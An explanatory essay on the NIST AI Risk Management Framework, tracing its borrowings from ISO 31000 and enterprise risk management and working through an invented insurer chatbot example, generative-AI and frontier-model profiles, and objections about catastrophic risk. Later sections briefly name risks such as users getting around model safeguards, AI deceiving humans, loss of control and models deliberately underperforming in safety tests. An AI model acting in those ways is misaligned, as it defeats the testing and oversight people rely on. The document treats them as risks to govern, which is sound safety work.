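# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its roots in enterprise risk management

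## What the framework took from enterprise risk management

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issued version 1.0 in January 2023, as Congress had directed in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The core of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a list of outcomes for an organisation to reach, grouped under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. An organisation may adopt the whole list or pick from it. The web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

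NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) states that AI risk management follows similar processes to other disciplines, and NIST took the framework's definitions, steps and layout from those disciplines. The one substantive change it made was to whose losses count as risk.

### From statute to version 1.0

The 2020 statute is part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. In it, Congress asked for "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST began in late July 2021 with a request for information, an open call for comment, and later extended the deadline from 19 August to 15 September (NIST, 2021). A workshop followed in October. NIST published the concept paper on 13 December and took comments on it until 25 January 2022.

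NIST then released the first of two full drafts on 17 March 2022, held a second workshop at the end of that month and accepted comments until 29 April. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 18 August. The agency finished version 1.0 after a third workshop in October.

NIST listed the Govern function last in the concept paper to stress that governance has to continue for as long as an AI system runs, and kept that order in the March draft. Version 1.0 lists Govern first, and NIST expects most users to begin there and then go on to Map.

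### Enterprise risk management and the ISO 31000 process

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks together, under its leadership and in light of its objectives. Without it, the lawyers tend to handle lawsuits, the IT department computer break-ins and the finance department bad debts, each with its own scale for rating risks and its own budget. Nobody is then well placed to notice that one event could cause all three, or that money spent on one risk would do more good against another.

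Of the general guides, NIST drew most openly on ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The guide applies to any organisation and any type of risk. It contains only guidelines, and ISO states that it cannot be used for certification. A third edition has reached the committee draft stage.

The process is easiest to follow with a case in mind. Suppose a bank wants to use AI software to decide on small loans.

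The bank begins with scope, context and criteria. It decides which activity to examine and which objectives are at stake, then studies its surroundings (the law, the economy, its customers) and its own culture, data and staff. Next it sets its risk criteria, which ISO describes as the amount and type of risk the organisation may or may not take, relative to its objectives, and the basis for judging how much a risk matters. The bank must also decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how to account for several risks occurring together. ISO calls for setting the criteria at the start, though the bank should revise them as it learns.

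The bank then assesses its risks in three steps. *Identification* means finding and describing the risks, including those whose sources the bank does not control, such as a flaw in a supplier's data. *Analysis* means judging how likely each event is, how bad the consequences would be, how well existing controls work, and how much confidence the estimates deserve. The bank may use numbers, verbal grades or both. ISO says that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques in such cases. *Evaluation* means comparing the results with the criteria. The bank may then decide to do nothing further, keep its present controls, study the risk more, consider treatment, or reconsider the objective.

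Risk treatment is what an organisation does about a risk. ISO lists seven options:

- avoid the risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity;
- take or increase the risk in order to pursue an opportunity;
- remove its source;
- change the likelihood;
- change the consequences;
- share the risk, for instance through contracts or insurance;
- retain it by informed decision.

An organization repeats risk treatment until it can accept the risk that remains. The bank might send every refusal to a human loan officer, check whether that worked, and treat the risk again if it cannot accept what remains. It should also expect that a treatment can introduce new risks. For example, the loan officers might come to approve whatever decision the software proposes.

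Three further activities accompany all of these steps. Monitoring and review test whether the process still works. Recording and reporting give managers a basis for decisions. Communication and consultation involve people inside and outside the organisation. ISO describes communication as promoting awareness and understanding, and consultation as gathering feedback and information for a decision.

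ISO calls the standing arrangements around this process the risk management framework. Top management issues a policy, assigns authority, provides money and people, and periodically checks whether the arrangements work. ISO makes top management accountable for managing risk and gives boards and similar bodies the job of oversight.

### The COSO framework

The other large ERM framework in American use grew out of accounting. It comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, financial executives and internal auditors. COSO also publishes a framework for internal control, the checks that keep a company's operations and reports in order. It issued its first ERM framework in 2004 and revised it in COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), which aims to have organisations consider risk when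 they choose a strategy as well as when they carry it out. The framework has five components: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. NC State's *COSO Revises Its ERM Framework* explains that 20 principles support these components. Management ranks risks by severity against the organisation's appetite for risk, chooses responses and then takes what the University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview* calls a "portfolio view" of the total.

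Parts of the AI RMF resemble COSO, especially its emphasis on culture and on the responsibility of senior leaders. This resemblance is weak evidence that NIST drew on COSO, because neither the concept paper nor version 1.0 mentions COSO, and ISO 31000 places the same emphasis on leadership.

### The borrowed definitions

NIST quotes ISO 31000 in defining risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". It defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and credits ISO 31000 for recognizing that those consequences may be positive, negative or both. For negative consequences, NIST adapts a definition from the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-130, which directs how federal agencies manage information. This definition makes risk a function of the harm an event would cause and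 the likelihood that it will occur, but NIST gives no formula for combining the two.

Two more terms come from ISO Guide 73, ISO's risk vocabulary. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. NIST is not quite consistent about residual risk, because under Manage it defines negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If the bank's human check catches most but not all wrongful refusals, those it misses are residual risk under the Guide 73 definition. Under the Manage wording, someone could leave them out by arguing that the bank has already mitigated that risk.

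The AI RMF has fewer options for treating risk than ISO does. Its four options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. Mitigation covers ISO's options of removing the source of a risk and changing its likelihood or consequences. The AI RMF omits ISO's option of taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, although it keeps ISO's view that consequences can be positive or negative and elsewhere asks organisations to plan for AI's benefits.

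The concept paper is the best evidence of how closely NIST worked from ISO's text. It gives the purpose of Map as "to find, recognize, and describe risks", with a footnote to the ISO clause on identification, and cites the clause on analysis under Measure. Its passage on checking the framework's effectiveness cites ISO's clauses on evaluation and improvement. Version 1.0 omits these footnotes but keeps some of the wording. The subcategory Govern 1.5 begins "Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process and its outcomes", which is exactly how a sentence in ISO's clause on monitoring begins.

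NIST also says in section 1.2.4 that AI risk management should become part of broader ERM strategies and processes, so that leaders treat AI risks alongside other critical risks such as cybersecurity and privacy. These risks overlap because an AI system can leak personal data or be hacked like any other software, and two teams with separate risk registers would handle the same problem twice. NIST cautions that effective risk management needs commitment at senior levels, and that using the AI RMF alone will not provide that commitment or the right incentives.

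### How the functions line up with ISO's clauses

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894:2023, which follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds material on AI where necessary. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of this guidance to parts of the AI RMF. A condensed version follows.

| AI RMF function | Standing arrangements (clause 5 of ISO/IEC 23894) | Process (clause 6 of ISO/IEC 23894) |
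|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership and commitment; integration; design; evaluation of the arrangements | General clause only |
| Map | Understanding the organisation and its context | Scope, context and criteria; identification of assets, risk sources, events and consequences; risk analysis; recording and reporting |
| Measure | Improvement | Risk criteria; identification of controls; assessment of consequences and likelihood; risk evaluation; monitoring and review; recording and reporting |
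| Manage | Implementation; evaluation of the arrangements; improvement | Risk treatment; monitoring and review; recording and reporting |

Govern corresponds almost entirely to the standing arrangements in ISO 31000, and Map, Measure and Manage divide up the standard's risk management process. Map and Measure both include assessing likelihood and consequences, so a company that already follows ISO 31000 cannot simply rename its steps. The crosswalk also matches ISO 31000 only to whole functions. For ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, NIST matched individual subcategories, which is more useful to someone trying to reuse existing paperwork.

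NIST's crosswalk lists one ISO clause, 6.2 on communication and consultation, as not mapping to the AI RMF. This is a little surprising, since the same crosswalk matches Govern with clause 5.4.5, on *establishing* communication and consultation. The AI RMF also devotes a whole category of Govern to engagement with outsiders, and under Measure it asks for ways in which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against results. Perhaps clause 6.2 was left unmatched because no single function corresponds to consultation at every step. The missing match is weak evidence that the AI RMF neglects consultation.

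### The layout came from cybersecurity

The framework's arrangement into functions, categories and subcategories comes from NIST's own earlier work, not from ISO 31000, which has none of them. In the concept paper, NIST proposed a core, profiles and implementation tiers, and said the structure and intended definitions were similar to those in its Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework. The core is the list of outcomes, and a profile adapts that list to one sector, technology or organisation. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then work on the gap between them.

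NIST dropped the tiers, which would have helped an organisation judge whether its processes and resources were sufficient for the risks it faced. It left them out of the March 2022 draft, noting that it might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful, and version 1.0 does not include them either.

The AI RMF also takes its focus on results from NIST's security and privacy frameworks, which NIST describes, like most approaches to risk management, as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive". A subcategory therefore describes an outcome, such as the organisation having determined and documented its risk tolerances, and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve it. The Privacy Framework's subtitle, *A Tool for Improving Privacy through Enterprise Risk Management*, already tied it to ERM. An organisation that had used either framework would recognise the structure of the AI RMF,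 which was presumably part of the appeal.

### Whose losses count

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. NIST adapted its account of risk from ISO's, but replaced the objectives with a list of those who may suffer harm: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

Suppose the bank's software refuses creditworthy applicants from one poor district. The bank loses little, because it has plenty of other customers. Under ISO's definition, the refusals are a risk to the extent that they affect the bank's objectives, perhaps because a lawsuit would cost money or because fair lending is one of its stated goals. Under NIST's definition, the applicants' loss counts in its own right, and the Map function calls for an estimate of its likelihood and magnitude even if it never costs the bank anything.

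NIST's July 2021 request for information, which the American Economic Association (2021) reposted, already covered risks to "individuals, organizations, and society". NIST wrote of "enterprise and societal risks" when it announced the first draft. In the concept paper, NIST went further and asked for attention to the aggregate risk from unlikely but very damaging effects of AI, including catastrophic risks to society. Few companies would have an objective against which to measure such a loss.

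The contrast with ISO should not be overstated. ISO counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder, calls for stakeholders' views to be considered when the organisation sets its criteria, and says that the case for treating a risk is broader than economics. The notes to Guide 73, which InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces, also give health and safety and environmental goals as examples of objectives. A bank that has made fair treatment of applicants a real objective would identify much the same risks under either definition. Organisations without such an objective have more room under ISO's definition to overlook harm that has no consequences for them.

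The framework includes harm to outsiders in the assessment, but the organisation still largely sets the limit of what is acceptable. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow existing law and sector rules and, where no guidelines exist, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. The bank therefore estimates the damage to the people it refuses and, where no outside rule applies, also decides how much of that damage is tolerable.

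The framework's one backstop is that if an AI system presents unacceptable risk, its development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST gives imminent significant impacts, severe harms already under way and catastrophic risks as examples, but attaches no numbers to them. It also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying a risk tolerance remain unresolved.

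## Carrying out Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

An organisation that applies the AI RMF sets its own risk tolerance, so it has to decide on a limit, find out whether a given AI system stays within it, and keep a record that someone else can check. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the subcategories for doing this. NIST also publishes the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions and questions for each subcategory. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary, and NIST plans to update it after revising the framework.

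In this invented example, an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their coverage. It will build the chatbot on a language model bought from a supplier, and it expects 100,000 conversations a month. It most fears that the chatbot will make a seriously wrong statement about coverage, such as telling a customer that their policy excludes an operation that it actually covers.

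### Govern

The board and senior executives do most of the work under Govern, and most of it applies to the whole company. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests that executives declare the company's risk tolerances and delegate the authority and money to act on them. It also suggests a board committee for AI risk that works within the company's wider ERM.

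Under Govern 1.3, an organization decides how much risk management each system needs. The NIST Playbook describes a typical approach of multiplying estimated impact by estimated likelihood and placing the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. Suppose the insurer rates both from 1 to 5. The chatbot gets 4 for each, and its score of 16 is in the red band. A tool that sorts incoming post gets 2 for each, and its score of 4 is in the green. The chatbot then needs full testing and an executive's signature, while the post sorter needs a short form. However, multiplication gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5), so a careful company would add a rule that any risk with the highest impact rating gets full treatment.

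In Govern 1.6, NIST asks companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems. An entry may hold the system's documentation, its incident plan, links to its source code and the names of the people responsible. With a good inventory, the insurer can quickly find out how many models it is running and how many customers they affect. NIST prefers that companies list every system, or at least the high-risk ones.

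By the end of Govern, the insurer should have a written policy, a rating scale, a list of who is responsible for what, and the inventory.

### Map

Map needs a mixed team. The insurer might include claims handlers and lawyers as well as software developers, and consult some customers. Under Map 1.1 the team documents the chatbot's purpose, its users, the laws that apply, the setting, the possible good and bad effects, and the team's own assumptions. NIST's *Map*, the matching Playbook chapter, suggests looking for alternatives that do not use AI. A searchable policy document might serve the insurer's customers better. NIST also tells organisations to expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools, so the team should assume that some customers will ask the chatbot whether to have the operation at all.

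Under Map 1.5, the company determines and documents its risk tolerance. NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the company will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. The insurer sets a maximum of 20 seriously wrong coverage statements a month, because its complaints staff can trace and correct about that many. It could instead have started from the error rate of its telephone staff. NIST considers some human baseline necessary for systems meant to replace human work, though it acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

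Under Map 5.1, the insurer estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. It has no test results yet, so it relies on other evidence that NIST lists, such as similar systems elsewhere, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The estimates will be rough, but they help the insurer decide how much testing to pay for.

NIST expects a company that has completed Map to know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. In the Playbook, NIST adds that the decision should be independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests, and that a company may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. Independence is hard to achieve because the executives with the authority to launch a product usually stand to gain from launching it. The insurer decides to build and test the chatbot, and files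 the decision with its description of the context, its risk tolerance and its impact estimates.

### Measure

Measure covers test, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST calls TEVV. Under Measure 1.1, the company chooses metrics for the risks it found in Map, starting with the most significant, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Measure 1.3 involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Under Measure 2.6, the company has to demonstrate that the system's residual risk does not exceed its risk tolerance. NIST lists Measure 2.6 under safety, but its definition of safety covers danger to health and property, so it can reasonably include wrong advice about cover for an operation.

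The insurer's testers run 5,000 conversations like those they expect from customers. They find 9 seriously wrong coverage statements, a rate of 0.18%. At 100,000 conversations a month, this implies 180 errors, nine times the tolerance. The insurer therefore plans to have staff check the chatbot's coverage answers before customers receive them. If the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 18 a month will get through, which is within tolerance.

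Nine is a small count, however, and another 5,000 conversations could easily have produced five errors or fourteen. If errors occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of nine is about 4 to 17. At the upper end, there would be about 340 errors a month before review and 34 after, well above the tolerance of 20.

NIST asks for test results "with associated measures of uncertainty", so the insurer should report the range along with the estimate. NIST does not specify which figure the insurer should base its decision on. The insurer could justify using 18 because it is the best single estimate and because it can withdraw a chatbot that turns out to do worse. But on standard statistical assumptions, there is roughly a two-in-five chance that the true average after review is above 20. The argument for using 34 is that customers should not bear the risk of a small test. That standard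 is demanding, since the testers would have had to find three errors or fewer in 5,000 conversations to meet it. If the error rate really is 0.18%, they would need to test roughly 190,000 conversations, nearly two months of expected traffic, to bring the upper figure down to 20.

The 90% catch rate is also an estimate. If reviewers catch 88%, nearly 22 errors a month get through, and even the best estimate exceeds the limit. Reviewers may well grow careless when only about one conversation in 550 contains a serious error. In the Playbook's entry for Map 3.5, NIST suggests evaluating human oversight for validity and reliability. The insurer could do this by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they find.

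Some harms will not appear in the count. A customer who gets an accurate but discouraging answer may never make a claim, and no tester would mark that answer as wrong. Under Measure 3.2, the company considers how to track risks like this one that current techniques cannot easily assess. The insurer might call a sample of customers a month later and ask what they did. Its record from Measure should contain the test conversations, the metrics, the results with their range, and the list of unmeasured risks. *Measure*, a chapter of NIST's Playbook, asks companies to justify leaving each risk on that list unmeasured.

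### Manage

Manage 1.1 contains the second go/no-go decision, in which the company determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The executives now have test results, which they lacked at the first decision. NIST's *Manage*, the last of the four Playbook chapters, describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice.

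Besides launching or cancelling the chatbot, the insurer's executives could offer it to half of the customers, in which case it would hold 50,000 conversations a month. The best estimate would then fall to 9 errors after review and the upper figure to 17, both within tolerance.

Under Manage 1.2 the company ranks its documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and under Manage 1.3 it plans a response to those it ranks high. All four of NIST's options for risk treatment are open to the insurer:

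- Human review mitigates the risk.
- Barring the chatbot from coverage questions avoids it.
- A contract that makes the supplier pay for some wrong answers transfers part of the cost, although a customer who went without an operation is no better off.
- The executives may accept what is left.

Under Manage 1.4, a company records the residual risk to end users and to any organisation that acquires the system. In the Playbook, NIST suggests listing risks that the company has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. The 18 errors that a strong control misses do not clearly fit any of these groups unless the executives have formally accepted them. The insurer should list them anyway, because they reach customers.

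Manage 2.4 requires a way to bypass or switch off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and people clearly responsible for doing so. NIST's suggested triggers include risks that exceed the tolerance and problems that the organisation lacks the capacity to fix. The insurer might decide in advance that telephone staff will take over if more than 20 serious errors reach customers in a month. It can switch off a chatbot built on a bought-in model, but may need the supplier to repair it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work (US agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI).

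### From the test result to the enterprise risk profile

So far the insurer has managed the chatbot's risk separately. Companies compare such a risk with their other risks using a risk register, a table with one entry for each risk, and an enterprise risk profile, a ranked summary of the most important risks for senior leaders. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how registers of technology risks feed into that profile. It is the draft of NIST's Special Publication 800-221 Revision 1, released on 22 October 2026 and open for comment until 7 December. The accompanying NIST bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists AI among the technology risks, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

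The insurer's entry might look like this when the executives meet to decide on a full launch. The $500 cost per error is invented, like the rest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Chatbot gives a customer a seriously wrong statement about coverage |
| Likelihood | 18 a month after review; 95% range from 8 to 34 |
| Tolerance | 20 a month, set before testing |
| Effect on customers | Treatment forgone; valid claims never made |
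| Effect on the insurer | About $108,000 a year; $204,000 at the upper figure; complaints and bad publicity |
| Response | Human review; launch to half of customers under consideration |
| Owner | Head of claims |

In its draft, NIST wants companies to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources sensibly. The draft recognises more than one way of quantifying these risks. The approach is already familiar in cybersecurity, where NIST (2025) describes how recording likelihood and impact helps an enterprise set priorities later.

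When a company combines AI risk with its other risks, it can easily drop losses to outsiders. An insurer that expects to pay out millions after a storm will hardly notice $204,000 a year, so the chatbot may never reach the risk profile. Worse, a customer who wrongly believes that a policy excludes an operation, and so never claims, saves the insurer money. Under the AI RMF, this is harm to the customer, but senior leaders will see it only if someone records it under mission or reputation.

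### Where the process goes wrong

The executives might see the figure of 34 and raise the tolerance to 40. NIST allows for this in the Playbook's entry for Manage 1.2, which suggests that organisations review their tolerances and "re-calibrate, as needed" in light of monitoring and assessment. Recalibrating is reasonable if, for instance, the insurer learns that each error does more harm than it had thought. But the same advice could justify a launch that the original limit would have stopped. One warning sign is a tolerance document dated later than the test report, especially if the result is the only reason given for the change.

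Risks that nobody can measure tend to drop out of the assessment, since a scoring system needs numbers and people can easily treat a blank as a zero. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. An auditor can find omitted risks by checking the Map record, where every risk should also appear in either the test results or the list of unmeasured risks.

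Independence of the assessors matters even in a test as simple as the insurer's, because someone has to judge which wrong answers are serious. If a developer reclassifies two of the nine as minor, the estimate after review falls from 18 to 14. Measure 1.3 calls only for people other than front-line developers to be "involved", so a close colleague of the developers would qualify. In the Playbook, NIST goes further and suggests managing testing separately from development. It notes that in some organisations the testers report through the risk function or directly to executives, which may help to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot. The warning signs of poor independence are the same names on the design documents and the test report, or one manager over both teams.

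The inventory is most likely to miss AI that the insurer did not build, and one that lists only in-house systems is almost certainly incomplete. A supplier may add an AI feature to software the insurer has used for years, without anyone at the insurer deciding to buy it. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of third-party material, including the large pre-trained models that other products run on. It also suggests treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. The insurer can find gaps by comparing its inventory with its purchasing records and its suppliers' update notices.

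### The argument over flexibility

NIST says the actions in the framework's core "do not constitute a checklist". An organisation with governance in place may carry out the functions in any order and choose among the categories and subcategories. Users of the Playbook can follow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like.

There are good reasons for the framework not to be a compulsory checklist. The same document has to serve a hospital group and a shop with a spam filter, and a fixed list would be too light for one or too heavy for the other. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges, depending on their capabilities and resources. A checklist would also reward companies for ticking boxes. An insurer, for example, could tick "tolerance documented" without thinking about what the tolerance should be.

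Critics complain that users can skip the hard parts of the framework. The insurer could write a policy, describe the chatbot's purpose, run its test and report 18 errors a month, but leave out the independent assessor, the upper figure, the unmeasured risks and the record of residual risk. NIST would still permit this use of the framework.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised related objections to the second draft. It asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI systems at all and on alternatives without AI, and it wanted NIST to address the incentives of profit-seeking organisations. Version 1.0 does include both go/no-go decisions, and Manage 2.1 asks organisations to consider viable alternatives. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, reads the framework more favourably. It says that Map recommends solutions without AI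 where they are more trustworthy and tells companies to stop systems that exceed their maximum risk tolerance. But the maximum tolerance is a suggestion in the Playbook, which users may ignore. NIST also concedes that using the framework will not provide the right incentives, so the ACLU's objection on that point still stands.

Letting companies choose the order of the subcategories probably does little harm, because NIST notes that some logically come before others. The insurer, for example, cannot compare its test with a tolerance it has not yet set. It is more troubling that companies can choose which subcategories to carry out, because no subcategory requires them to list the ones they leave out. NIST asks for such a list only under Measure 1.1, for risks and characteristics that go unmeasured. A company could easily extend the practice to the whole framework by recording each subcategory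 it omits and the reason.

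## Using the framework for generative and frontier models

An insurer that buys a chatbot knows what it wants the chatbot to do, but the company that trained the underlying language model knows much less about how the model will be used, because its customers decide that. NIST has adapted the AI RMF to such models. The harder question is whether the framework can handle catastrophic risk from frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability.

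### The Generative AI Profile

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video that resembles its training data. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, adapts the AI RMF to this technology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST to write it. NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests in a footnote that they can be grouped by whether they come from malfunction, misuse or effects on society at large.

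| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaked or inferred personal data | All three |
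| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources for training and running models | Society |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups; overly uniform output | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust, emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier hacking; attacks on the AI system itself | Misuse |
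| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets | Society |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material; intimate images without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models and software from suppliers | Malfunction |

The list may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, according to a note now on the framework's web edition (NIST, 2023). The profile's entries on information integrity and the environment address some of the same topics.

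The Generative AI Profile lists 212 suggested actions after the risks. Each action has a code that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. For example, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under Govern 1.3. Each action also has tags that show which of the 12 risks it addresses, so a company worried about one risk can pull out the actions with that tag.

The actions cover 49 of the 72 subcategories. NIST attributes the gaps to the scope of the public working group behind the profile, which considered only governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (the record of where a text or image came from and who changed it). The subcategories without actions include Map 1.5, on setting risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed. NIST says the original framework and its Playbook still apply there, and some actions under Govern 1.3 touch on both subjects. Even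 so, the profile gives developers little advice specific to generative AI on how much risk to accept.

### Weapons information as an example

In the draft profile, NIST called the first risk on the list "CBRN Information", the name that appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). The final version adds "or Capabilities" to the name and also discusses specialised AI tools that help to design chemicals or biological agents.

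Suppose a company plans to train a large model that it expects to be good at biology. Thirty-one of the profile's actions carry the CBRN tag. Before development starts, the company should write a test plan and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003), set minimum thresholds for approving deployment (GV-1.3-002) and bring in national security professionals (GV-2.1-004). It should review the training data for weapons information and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004).

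Once the model exists, the company checks that it properly handles requests for help with building weapons (MS-2.6-006) and regularly tests whether users can get around its safeguards (MS-2.6-007). The company should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk proves unacceptable (GV-1.3-007), and keep monitoring for CBRN risks after release (MG-4.1-002).

The list of tasks is sensible, but the company still has to decide how much help with a weapon would be unacceptable, and NIST offers neither a figure nor a method for choosing one.

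The profile's account of the danger of biological attacks is also dated. In July 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provided. That research covered the models available at the time, so a developer has to repeat the comparison for each new model. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The profile's 12 risks do not include loss of human control over an AI system.

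### The instruction to stop and the Berkeley profile

The AI RMF's instruction to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" is the best evidence that the framework can handle catastrophic risk. The sentence appears in section 1.2.3 and in NIST's web chapter *Framing Risk* (2023). The instruction covers development as well as release, which matters for a model that could do damage inside the company training it.

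However, the sentence is in the framework's introduction, outside the 72 subcategories, so a company that works only from the subcategories could miss it. The Generative AI Profile partly addresses this with its action on planning a halt. A neighbouring action, GV-1.3-006, includes cases where "large-scale risks could occur" as an example of unacceptable risk, which is arguably a lower threshold than catastrophic risks being *present*.

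Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have tried to turn the instruction into practical guidance. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) addressed catastrophic risk while NIST was still drafting the framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a full profile for developers of the most advanced models. It organizes its advice under the AI RMF's subcategories and marks some steps as the minimum that any user of the profile should carry out.

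Two of these minimum steps address subcategories for which NIST's profile has no actions. Under Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and they quote NIST's instruction to stop as an example. Under Manage 1.1, they say developers should repeat the go/no-go decision before committing to each major stage of, or investment in, development or deployment, after checking or updating all the other high-priority steps. A company might therefore have to decide before a large training run as well as before release, by which time it has already spent the money and has customers waiting.

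The other minimum steps inform that decision. They include asking whether the model could cause catastrophic harm (Map 5.1), having testers look for dangerous abilities (Measure 1.1), and tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure (Measure 3.2). The possible harms listed under Map 5.1 include deception of humans and loss of control over a system. The 2025 version gives more detail on models that deliberately underperform in safety tests.

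The Berkeley profile shows that the framework's structure can accommodate catastrophic risk. But like the framework, the profile is voluntary, and it leaves the developer to set the risk thresholds.

### Objections and replies

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of the risk management process, roughly following the order of ISO 31000. It finds that most AI risk management standards address narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and that some new safety practices at frontier developers may undermine established risk management. It sorts the open problems by whether they stem from a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, or poor implementation of agreed practices. All three kinds of problem are relevant to the AI RMF.

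One objection is that the developer sets the risk tolerance while outsiders bear most of the harm. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so a disaster worse than that costs its shareholders nothing extra. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than the possible victims would. Two of NIST's four risk treatment options, transferring and accepting risk, do nothing for those victims. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from what they call mitigation, because neither makes the harm less likely or less severe.

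NIST counts harm to people outside the developer's organisation and defers to outside rules on how much risk is acceptable. This works well where a regulator has set a limit. Otherwise the developer decides, and none of the 72 subcategories gives the people who could be harmed any power over that decision.

The Map function is also difficult to apply to general-purpose models because it starts from a context of use, and these models have many possible purposes, users and settings. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but that methods for doing so are immature and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

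The gap is narrower than it looks, because a developer can map broad types of use and misuse, as the Berkeley profile recommends, and leave the details to companies further along the chain. The insurer with its chatbot can describe its own customers far better than the model's developer could. Barrett and colleagues propose that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or much more than others in the chain. NIST's profile also suggests warning systems to detect when people start using a model in a new field, where the original assumptions may fail (MP-4.1-008). These measures deal fairly well with uses that someone has thought of, but help less with abilities that nobody expected the model to have.

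The objection I find hardest to answer is that Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood of each impact, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by experts from companies and universities in China and elsewhere, describes the conditions that could trigger such events as "insufficiently understood". NIST lets a company document a risk as unmeasured and track it by other means. But Measure 2.6 requires the company to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, which it cannot do for a risk of unknown size.

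### How little a clean test proves

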